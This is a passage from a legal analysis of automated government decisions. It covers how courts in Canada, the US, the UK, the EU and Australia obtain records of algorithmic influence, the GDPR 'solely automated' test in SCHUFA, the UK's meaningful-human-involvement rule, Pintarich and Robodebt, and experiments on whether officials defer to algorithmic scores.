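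The judge may also need to know how often the tool is wrong, which a single accuracy figure can hide. Williams (2022), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes a system that must pick out 14 suns from 23 shapes. It picks seven shapes, four of them suns, so its "precision" (the share of its picks that are right) is 4/7 and its "sensitivity" (the share of all suns that it finds) is 4/14. For somebody with a warning on her file, precision matters most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 job letters are forged, and a tool flags nine of the forgeries along with 40 honest letters. The department could truthfully call the tool about 96% accurate, even though 40 of its 49 warnings would be wrong.

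Quispe's best argument may be that the process was unfair, but she can make it only if she finds out that the warning led the officer to distrust her employer's letter. In Canadian visa cases, an officer who doubts that a document is genuine generally has to let the applicant respond, whereas an officer who accepts the document but finds it too weak generally does not. Quispe's refusal letter mentions weak ties, which suggests that the officer found her evidence too weak. If the officer instead distrusted the employer's letter because of the warning, the officer probably owed her a chance to reply. She could have explained in one sentence that a different firm in the building supplied the forgeries.

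Bias in law traditionally concerns a decision-maker with a stake in the outcome or a closed mind. Sales quotes a Scottish case that defines it more broadly, as the presence of a factor that could prevent "the bringing of an objective judgment to bear". A warning that officers habitually obey might fit that definition. A tool could also disadvantage one nationality even if every officer who uses it is open-minded. Sales notes that this kind of bias may be very hard to detect until a system has produced enough decisions to show a pattern, so even a perfect record of Quispe's own case might not reveal it.

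### What reaches a Canadian court

In Canadian immigration cases, the department whose decision is being challenged compiles the record. The Government of Canada's *Federal Courts Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection Rules* (2021) require it to include the decision and written reasons, "all relevant documents" in its possession or control, and any affidavits and transcripts from a hearing. An older version of the rule, quoted by Tao, used the phrase "all papers relevant to the matter". "Documents" describes a spreadsheet better than "papers" does, but the department must still have kept the spreadsheet, and someone there must consider it relevant.

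Tao also points out that the record arrives only after a judge grants leave, meaning permission for the case to go ahead. Quispe, who applied from abroad, would have 60 days to ask for leave. She would then have to persuade a judge that her case was arguable before she could check the record for the warning, although the judge can order particular documents sooner.

Other federal cases follow Rule 317 of the Government of Canada's *Federal Courts Rules* (2006), under which a party asks the decision-maker for relevant material that the party doesn't have. One dispute about this rule concerned a forecasting model. The Canadian Transportation Agency caps what railways may earn from moving western grain, partly on the basis of a forecast price index. As Dino (2023), in *Federal Court of Appeal allows documents disclosure*, reports, the Canadian National Railway argued that an inaccurate forecast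 had lowered its cap unreasonably, and it asked for material on the models. The agency objected. The Federal Court of Appeal ordered the agency to hand over everything the railway had specified except one briefing note, which deliberative privilege protected. (This privilege keeps a decision-maker's internal deliberations confidential.)

The court warned that an agency withholding what it relied on could "become a law unto itself, accountable to no one except itself". Stratas (2026) repeats those words in *Jewish National Fund of Canada Inc. v. Minister of National Revenue*. The railway's case is a useful precedent for anyone seeking the model behind a government figure. But the railway knew there was a forecast and could name what it wanted, whereas Quispe doesn't know there was a warning.

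Canadian judges also differ over how much the record includes beyond the material in front of the decision-maker. In a rail safety case, *Canadian National Railway Company v. Minister of Transport*, Duchesne (2025) upheld an order for further documents. According to Canadian Lawyer, the court confirmed that the record can include related material that might have informed or underpinned the decision, at least within an ongoing regulatory project. The official had expressly relied on "other factors" and "current railway practice".

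The court reached the opposite result in a 2026 dispute over an airport security contract, summarised in Canadian Lawyer's *Universal Protection Service of Canada Corporation v. Paladin Airport Security Services Ltd*. It refused to give a losing bidder the notes of the staff who had scored the bids, because the bidder did not claim that the notes had reached the board that made the decision. A visa-sorting rule is like those notes because the officer never sees it, but it is also like the material in the rail case because it helped determine how the officer came to examine the file. Neither ruling was about software, and a court could reasonably follow either.

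An applicant can seek evidence beyond the record, but needs some evidence to begin with. In the Jewish National Fund case, a charity that had lost its registration alleged bias, and successive orders to search for documents had produced a file of more than 13,000 pages. Stratas held that a court should make such an order only if it is proportionate and the allegation of "maladministration", which covers bias, abuse of process and dishonesty, has an "air of reality". The applicant needs more than suspicion. There must be a tangible concern supported by some direct or circumstantial evidence, and the applicant may not cross-examine the other side to find that evidence.

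The bidder in the airport case met this test on one issue because it had internal emails in which staff said of a pricing problem, "we can freely address post award". Few visa applicants will have comparable evidence. The test sensibly guards against fishing expeditions, and Stratas tells judges to keep the danger of immunity "front of mind" when they apply it. But the department usually holds the best evidence that software steered an officer, so applicants have to ask for that evidence without being able to show it. It is also unclear whether an officer's honest but excessive reliance on a tool would count as maladministration.

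Secrecy is an easier problem. Stratas wrote in *Lukács* that a court faced with confidential material should ask "Confidential from whom?" The court can seal a document, black out parts of it, or read it privately and give the applicant a summary. IRCC worries that applicants would game its sorting rules. That is a fair reason to keep the rules from the public, but a judge could still see them.

### How other legal systems fill the file

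American courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency relied on when it made the order. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what decision records should preserve, traces this rule to the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision of 1943, under which courts look to the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". The Court applied similar thinking in *Overton Park* (1971), after the transportation secretary approved a highway through a Memphis park without formal findings. The government defended the approval with affidavits prepared for the litigation. The Court called these post hoc rationalisations and sent the case back for review on the full record that had been before the secretary. In *Regents* (2020), about the end of a programme that protected people brought to the United States as children, the Court held that an agency may later elaborate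 on its original reasons but may not add new ones.

These rules would stop a department from inventing a better reason for refusing Quispe after she sued, but they would do less to uncover the warning. *Overton Park* let courts question officials about their thinking where no findings existed, but required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour first if the official had made findings at the time of the decision. Even a stock paragraph on the file could therefore keep a court from questioning the officer about the warning.

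English courts rely much more on the government's own account. Sales explains that they seldom order disclosure of documents or hear witnesses in judicial review. In return, public authorities owe the court a duty of candour, and must fully explain the relevant facts and their reasons for the decision, including facts that hurt their case. This duty can be broader than handing over a file, since a department would have to mention a relevant warning even if no document recorded it. But a department can disclose only what it knows. If its system never logged which documents an officer opened, even a candid witness can offer little beyond the officer's memory, and an officer who handles dozens of files a day is unlikely to remember a particular one.

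Sales would apply the duty of candour before a claim begins when the challenge is to an automated system, because claimants otherwise can't learn enough to get permission to proceed. He would also have courts more readily extend the time limit in such cases, which normally requires claimants to bring the claim promptly and within three months. *The Inscrutable Code* (2025), an article on automated government in the UK, proposes making algorithmic audits part of a stronger duty of candour, which would give the court better evidence than the department's general impression of its own tool.

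Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights require the EU's institutions to state reasons. The Court of Justice requires the institutions to disclose their reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion", as Brandes notes, and treats inadequate reasons as a defect separate from whether the decision was right. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that when administrations use AI, the reasons must be detailed, especially about the information and data used. They are concerned about the officer who only pushes "the final button" after software has prepared the content of the case, and who may have neither the practical means nor the time to search the databases again by hand.

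This approach is attractive because the affected person would learn about the machine's part from the decision itself, before having to sue. Quispe would read in her letter that the department had compared her employer's address with earlier cases. But this is Galetta and Hofmann's view of what the duty requires for automated decisions, and an institution might still argue that it meets the duty by giving clear reasons for the outcome.

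### Explaining how, and giving reasons why

Much of the disagreement about records comes from treating reasons and explanations as the same thing. According to Brandes's summary, *Administrative law and the machines of government* (Cobbe, 2019) distinguishes explaining how a decision was made from giving reasons why it was made. "Her employment does not give her strong enough ties to Peru" is a reason. It identifies a consideration that counts against Quispe, and a judge can ask whether the law allows that consideration and whether her documents support it. "The software matched her employer's address, the officer saw the warning and then selected a stock paragraph" is an explanation, because it describes the sequence of events without justifying the decision.

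A department can therefore supply either the explanation or the reasons without the other. It could publish the whole decision tree that put Quispe in the non-routine stream and still owe her a reason for the refusal. Her file went to an officer because she had no earlier Canadian visa, but that alone is not a legal ground for refusing her. An officer could also write two thoughtful pages on her ties to Peru without mentioning the warning that prompted them. A court needs the reasons to judge whether the decision was justified, and the explanation to judge whether those reasons were those of the person whom the law empowered to decide.

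Cobbe also warns that public bodies may offer retrospective justifications. This is an obvious temptation when a tool's output came first and a lawyer is looking for grounds to support it. Such justifications need not be lies, because people who look back at a decision can sincerely find good reasons for it. Brandes points out that even if a late account is true, readers cannot distinguish it from a rationalisation.

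English courts generally don't let officials who had to give reasons at the time replace or expand them afterwards, and Sales thinks the same caution should apply to automated decisions. Courts are more flexible where nobody gave reasons at the time, and Sales suggests that they should, in principle, be more willing to accept later reasons if the decision was automated, since it may be hard to generate reasons at the time without slowing the system down. He thinks courts should still examine these later reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official can't explain why the system reached its result.

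Automation can record its own steps more easily than people can record theirs, so it would be odd if using it gave departments more time to work out why they had acted. Sales himself lists a good audit trail among the benefits of well-designed systems. The argument for leniency is weaker still where an officer signs, because the officer was there and could have made a note. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal took that view of ordinary human contact in a 2025 tax case, saying that if the tax agency had phoned or emailed the taxpayer, as it suggested it had, it should have written a file note and put it in the certified record.

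The rule against later reasons does not exclude stock wording. Somebody wrote the paragraph used in Quispe's case long before she applied, so it was on the file in time, but it may never have been the officer's reason.

### Can the existing grounds reach a machine's influence?

Sales thinks that the law already has most of the principles it needs, and so do Kazim and Tomlinson. Kazim and Tomlinson name the rule on relevant considerations, the rule against fettering and the duty of inquiry as principles that courts could use to catch automation bias, the tendency to trust machine output too readily. They noted in 2023 that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

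Kazim and Tomlinson expect some cases to be simple. If an officer ignores the deed to Quispe's house, Quispe can see that the reasons don't mention it and argue that the officer failed to consider something relevant. The court needn't find out whether the software caused the omission. Cases are harder when the claim depends on whether the software influenced the officer. They give the example of a triage system where every case with a high-risk flag ends in an adverse decision. A court would have to ask whether officers had come to depend on the flag, and Kazim and Tomlinson doubt that many officials will openly admit that "the computer says no". Data on patterns of decisions is more likely to reveal this dependence, but only if the government collects the data in enough detail and publishes it.

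If officers refuse 90% of flagged applicants and 40% of the rest, they may be deferring to the flag, or the flagged applications may be weaker. The refusal rate for applicants whose flags later proved mistaken would be more telling. If officers refused these applicants nearly as often as other flagged ones, and far more often than similar applicants without a flag, it would be hard to believe that they had examined each case for themselves. A department can calculate that rate only if it records both the flags and their later correction.

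Courts may also be reluctant to do this kind of work. Sales cites a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling that cautioned against asking judges to decide, as a statistical exercise, whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. He proposes that, where there are signs of a systemic problem, the burden should move to the public authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the individual case, because the authority has the information. Courts already draw adverse inferences against parties who could call a witness on a relevant fact and don't.

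This seems more promising for automation than the Canadian threshold, although Sales also wants some indication of a problem before the burden shifts. Under his approach, the authority would then have to account for the system, whereas a Canadian applicant who clears the threshold gets a search for documents, which may turn up nothing if nobody created any.

### If the reasons are good, why look at the tools?

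A government lawyer could fairly answer that most of this is irrelevant. The court reviews a decision, and the officer has adopted the written reasons as the basis for it. If those reasons are lawful, fit the evidence and support the refusal, the applicant has received what she is legally entitled to. Long before software, officers read colleagues' notes, remembered the last forged letter they had seen and copied standard paragraphs, and courts did not require them to account for every influence. Deliberative privilege exists partly to prevent such inquiries. The Jewish National Fund litigation shows how slow and expensive these inquiries can become, in proceedings that Parliament meant to be quick.

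The reasons and the documents are largely enough to decide a claim that the decision was irrational or poorly justified, since a judge can test the reasons against the documents without knowing who or what suggested them. They are also enough for many claims about relevant considerations, for the same reason that Kazim and Tomlinson's simple cases are simple. The case for relying on them is strongest where the law allows only one answer. Stratas describes rare "inevitable result" cases, in which the facts and a non-discretionary rule are so clear that no other decision would have been reasonable, and even bias makes no difference. For example, if an applicant has not paid a compulsory fee, it hardly matters that software detected this.

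Even when the reasons are good, a court can't use them to test other grounds of review. They can't show that the officer adopted them after thinking about the case, which is the issue in claims of delegation and fettering. They don't reveal an adverse warning that the applicant never had a chance to answer, or an irrelevant factor that influenced the officer but was left out of the text. A paragraph that accurately describes the wholesaler's letter might be based on the letter or on a digest of it. The reasons given to one applicant also can't show whether a tool treats her nationality worse than others, since each refusal may look sensible on its own.

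The argument is weakest where the officer has real discretion. Two conscientious officers could read Quispe's file and disagree, and each could write reasons that a court would uphold. Sound reasons for refusing her therefore show that the officer could lawfully refuse, but not that the officer made that choice. The comparison with human advisers doesn't solve this problem either, because a colleague's hunch affects only the files that colleague sees, while a rule in a program can push thousands of discretionary decisions the same way.

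The omission can also persist after a successful challenge. Suppose Quispe wins because the stock paragraph did not address the deed to her house. The usual remedy is a fresh decision by another officer, who will open her application and still find "check employment" in the row.

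## When does the law treat the machine's output as the decision?

If the law treated the "check employment" warning as a decision, Quispe could challenge it as well as the refusal, and if she won, the warning might be removed from the row before the next officer looked. If the warning is only a step towards a decision, she has to challenge the refusal and hope that the warning is disclosed in the process.

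The classification can also determine what protection a person has. Under EU data protection law, a person can usually demand a human review and information about the logic involved if a machine alone made the decision about them. These rights don't apply if an official refused them. In Australia, judges have held that a letter generated by software was not a decision, so the taxpayer who received it couldn't hold the government to it.

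### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour.

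The leading ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The court treats the right as a prohibition, so it binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. The three exceptions are where full automation is necessary for a contract with the person, where the person explicitly consents, and where a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Government agencies will mostly need the last exception. The safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation must also disclose that it uses automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

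These rules depend on the word "solely", so an agency that finds them inconvenient can avoid them by putting an official between the program and the letter. Breaking the rules can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 decisions to an €825 million fine on Uber.

### The credit score that was a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to repay their debts. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

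OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. IRCC defends its sorting tools in much the same way.

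The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling. On the effects, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU therefore held that if the recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

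On the narrower reading, SCHUFA's score was only a preparatory step and the bank alone made the decision. The CJEU rejected this reading because it would have left OQ with no one to get an explanation from. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it never had the information. Like the bank, an officer who sees a warning but not the rule behind it lacks the information to explain it.

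The scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The ruling is clever because the CJEU did not have to ask whether the bank's staff thought for themselves. A loan officer may well have been in the loop for OQ's loan, but the court found that the score was itself an earlier decision, made with nobody in the loop.

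### How strong is "strongly"?

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. If banks had ignored low scores half the time, the same score would probably have been only information. The legal status of an output can thus depend on how its recipients behave. The company that produced the output may know little about that behaviour, and the person it concerns will know even less.

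Suppose two benefits offices in an EU country buy the same fraud score. The first stops payments to 970 of the 1,000 claimants with a high score, and the second to 500 of 1,000. On the CJEU's reasoning, the score is very probably a decision in the first office and probably not in the second. But suppose two officials split the second office's files equally, and one stopped payments in 475 cases and the other in 25. The claimants whose files went to the official who stopped 475 have the same complaint as those in the first office. The office-wide figure does not show this, so a court would need the figures for each official.

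A high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance either, since a careful official would often agree with a good score. The CJEU didn't have to address this problem because the national court had already found that the banks depended on the score. A government defending its own tool would surely raise the problem, and the court would then want to know how long officials spent on each file and which documents they opened.

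"Almost all cases" is also a hard standard to meet. Canada is outside the GDPR, but suppose an EU member state copied IRCC's sorting model for China, and officers refused about 40% of applicants in the lowest tier, the rate IRCC built that tier around. Most applicants in the tier would still get visas, so it would be hard to argue that the sorting had decided the outcome. The sorting might still have led to some refusals by inviting closer scrutiny, and Article 22 would probably give those applicants no remedy.

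The CJEU also stressed that the case involved "three stakeholders": the borrower, the agency and the bank. A department that runs the software and employs the officers could argue that the ruling doesn't cover it, because it holds all the information and can explain everything. I think the ruling does cover such a department, because the court's reading of "decision" and its finding on effects don't depend on who owns the software.

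### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of it. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This test concerns the quality of the human's involvement, whereas the CJEU focused on how much power the machine's output had. Anyone applying the UK test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

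The consequences have also changed, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". He says the provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation can fully automate most other significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

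The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it allows a minister to make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore settle in advance, for a whole class of cases, a question that a court would otherwise have to decide from evidence.

The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their processing counts as entirely automated only if it includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated even if the official on the loop never looked at the screen. For everyone else, the Act requires more than an official's position in the process.

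The data protection regulator, the ICO, set out its reading in March 2026 in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ("ADM" is automated decision-making.) The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
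- take into account the relevant data and factors

For a decision about a person to count as human, someone must be involved in that particular decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The human must also act before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. In an example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness. If the HR manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, a human has made the decision.

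If an official looks at a case only after a complaint, the original decision still counts as automated. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this later review "human intervention", which the organisation must offer people because the original decision was automated.

The draft is less clear about simple rules. It says that a system makes no decision if it only applies a rule that a human has set, as when a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept. Suppose a visa office's system approves the eligibility of anyone who has visited in the past ten years. The office could argue that a human made that decision when writing the rule. But the draft also says that designing a system is not meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a real person. The distinction seems to depend on how much the system evaluates the individual. Applying a single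 rule about past visits might not count as a decision, while applying 159 rules derived from old refusals might, but it is hard to say where the line is.

That uncertainty may last for a while. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. Regulations in force since 12 May also require it to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *Automated decision-making* (2026), a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, expected the code later in the year. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

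The draft tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved, but it does so in a single sentence that government departments could easily overlook. The ICO has thought along these lines for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's earlier warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The machine may be right, but a reviewer who always agrees with it needs other evidence that the review took place.

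Organisations' own descriptions are a poor guide to whether a person or the machine makes the decision. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement.

### Does a "solely" rule reward a token official?

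Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies call for. Yet the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame onto junior staff. Green calls this a regulatory loophole and counts Article 22 among the policies that permit an algorithm because a human is present.

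The objection applies especially to the word "solely". If the restrictions stop applying once a person takes part, the easiest way to comply is to add a person, and the word does not require that person to be competent.

Under SCHUFA, a bank cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by hiring someone to sign every refusal. If the refusals still follow the score in almost all cases, the score remains the decision. The UK test leads to the same result for a different reason, because a person who signs without reading is not meaningfully involved. The new UK rules also reduce the incentive to use a token official, since most fully automated decisions are now lawful with safeguards. The main reason left would be to avoid those safeguards, which could still tempt an agency that would otherwise have to offer human review to a hundred thousand people.

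Neither test addresses Green's more basic point, that sincere and trained people may fail to catch a machine's errors. An officer could meet all five of the ICO's criteria, which concern authority, training and effort, and still follow a bad score. The SCHUFA test would cover this only if officers nearly always followed the score. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and would make that justification subject to public review and approval. This would deal with bad systems earlier than any court could, but it would not show a judge what happened in a particular case, so it can't replace evidence about the officer.

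### A letter that was not a decision

In the European cases, people want the law to recognise that a machine made the decision, whereas Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, wanted a court to find that a computer-generated letter contained a human decision in his favour.

Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), he owed about A$1.16 million in November 2014, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The request went to an officer, Mr Celantano, who had the legal power to grant it but believed a sum this large needed a more senior officer's approval.

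After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter that thanked Pintarich for his promise to pay and agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano did not read it before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part.

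All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that to decide to cancel interest, an official must go through "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and then express the result outwardly. The letter was the outward sign, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest.

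The judges took this two-part description from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed a decision before further submissions arrived the same day. The dispute was over whether the decision was already final, and nobody doubted that the member had thought about the case. Justice Kerr, dissenting in *Pintarich*, accepted that the description fits most decisions but objected to using it as a test in such a different setting.

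Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter because it did not match what they had been thinking. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received a mistyped version and signed it unread, the letter would still have been a decision. Neither Pintarich nor the bank had reason to suspect a mistake. Kerr also argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when departments already rely on automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

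The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such situations were unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this because human and automated work had become so closely entangled. The majority's caution has some merit, since a faulty template could otherwise commit a tax office to thousands of agreements nobody intended. But the recipient sees only the letter, so a test that depends on what the officer was thinking leaves people unable to tell whether they have a decision. The same reasoning could also make it harder to challenge a refusal that no human considered.

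Celantano's evidence was crucial. He testified that he had made no decision, and his note from the time recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. The majority remarked that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. Here the officer's note helped the government, so a fuller record doesn't always favour the individual.

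Parliament can avoid the problem by giving a program the power to decide. Kerr cited a law on registering business names that already does this. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts Australia's federal legislation, advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme's software spread each yearly total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

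A person might be out of work from July to December, honestly report no income, and then earn A$26,000 between January and June. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The software would then treat the person as having had A$1,000 a fortnight in undeclared income while on benefits. Officials had previously looked into such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes by finding payslips that were years old.

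The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). Santow and Sacher (2026) put the number affected at half a million and the cost of addressing the injustice at about $2 billion. They write that the stress contributed to self-harm in some cases. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, found the scheme unlawful.

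The absence of officials was only part of what made the scheme unlawful. In a 2019 court case, the government conceded that averaged income could not by itself establish the debt. An official who signed the same notice on the same evidence would also have acted unlawfully. Removing officials also removed the step at which somebody might have phoned an employer and discovered that the person had not been working in October, and a rule requiring only a human signature would not have restored that step.

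The Royal Commission called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, according to *Use of automated decision-making by government* from the Attorney-General's Department. The government has given the Attorney-General the task of developing one, iTnews reports in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, but federal law has so far changed only piecemeal.

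From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) notes that, under the regulator's guidance, having a human review the output does not take a decision outside this duty. This avoids the trouble with "solely". But a privacy policy describes an organisation's general practice, so a person who reads it still won't know what happened in their own case.

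Two bills from 2026 took opposite approaches to automating discretion. One, on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, proposed to let automated systems exercise discretion, make evaluative judgments and form a "state of mind", according to Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*. This seems to be an attempt to supply by statute the mental process missing in *Pintarich*. Santow and Sacher criticised the bill for lacking safeguards. The other, which the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September, would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support it, preferring to develop its own safeguards.

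### What each test requires as evidence

A court or regulator would need different evidence about the officer under each of these tests.

| Test | What has to be established | Useful evidence about the officer |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA (EU) | Whether the recipient draws strongly on the output | How officers decide many cases with the same output, preferably broken down by officer |
| Meaningful human involvement (UK) | Whether a human had a real part in this decision before it took effect | Authority and training, what the officer reviewed in this case, and when |
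| *Pintarich* (Australia) | Whether somebody with the power to decide reached a conclusion | Notes or testimony about what the officer considered, and how the letter was produced |
| Disclosure duty (Australia) | Whether a program made the decision or substantially helped | Little, since human review does not remove the duty |

The tests can give different results for the same file. Suppose Quispe's officer spent half an hour on her documents, fully understood the warning and was free to ignore it, but officers in that office refuse 97% of applicants with such a warning. Under SCHUFA, the warning could well be the decision. Under the UK test, a human probably made the decision. Now suppose the officer refused her within seconds of seeing the warning, in an office where colleagues usually disregard such warnings. SCHUFA would probably not apply, while the UK test would probably treat the refusal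 as solely automated. An Australian court might find that the officer had reached a conclusion, however quickly, and so had made a decision.

Canadian judges have not adopted any of these tests. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 case about Chinook, the Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, although software had assembled some of the input. If a Canadian court applied the European or British test to Quispe's refusal, IRCC would have trouble supplying the evidence, because it does not track risk indicators across the department or keep officers' working notes.

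## Does an officer who signs a decision exercise independent judgment?

Rosa Quispe's officer may have read "check employment" and stopped there, and automation bias could explain why. But researchers have also documented algorithm aversion, the opposite habit of discounting a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperforms the human alternative. So it isn't safe to assume either that officials defer to software or that they don't.

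Green reviewed the research in 2022 and was pessimistic about human oversight. Three large experiments with working professionals have appeared since, two of them on real decisions, and taken together, their results are more mixed.

### Hiring and lending with a biased tool

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues examined whether human overseers stop a biased tool from discriminating in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could keep or return money lent to them. The researchers then trained tools to predict who would do well. The "fair" tools ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" tools used both and strongly favoured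 men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they picked had performed. About a third worked without a tool, a third saw grades from a fair tool, and a third saw grades from a generic tool. The researchers told the professionals which kind of tool they had, and warned those with a generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

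Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory tools as readily as the fair ones. Those who worked without a tool tended to favour women. Those who used the fair tools showed no such tendency, while those who used the generic tools discriminated against women and against Italians. In its summary of the experiment, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

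Yet these professionals often overruled the tool. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behavior as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The tool still changed whom they hired, though anyone who saw them overrule it so often would naturally conclude that they were thinking for themselves.

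The professionals' own preferences also mattered, about as much with a tool as without one. The tool's bias seems to have added to theirs instead of replacing it.

The study's setting differed from a government office in that participants worked in the private sector and chose between strangers using six characteristics, with no documents to open. Quispe's officer could find information that the software didn't have, such as that a different firm had supplied the forged letters. But the 13 participants who gave follow-up interviews described problems that officials may well share. They saw themselves as representing their employer's interests, got little feedback on whether their decisions were right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool.

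### University admissions: a null result

A field experiment at a selective US university found almost no effect. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 real applications from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on its predicted chance of admission. Because it would have been unethical to give some applicants scores known to be worse, the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but trained on slightly different past data, and randomly chose which model's score the officer would see.

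The models disagreed about more than 70% of applicants, so the same person might appear as a 5 or a 7 depending on the draw. Applicants who drew the higher score would have got in more often if the officers had simply followed it, but on average it did not meaningfully improve their chances, even where the models disagreed substantially.

This is strong evidence that experienced professionals can see a score without following it, since the sample was large and the decisions were real. The university also made independence easier by using the score as a rough signal of which applications to read early, never as a cut-off. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters that the models did not use.

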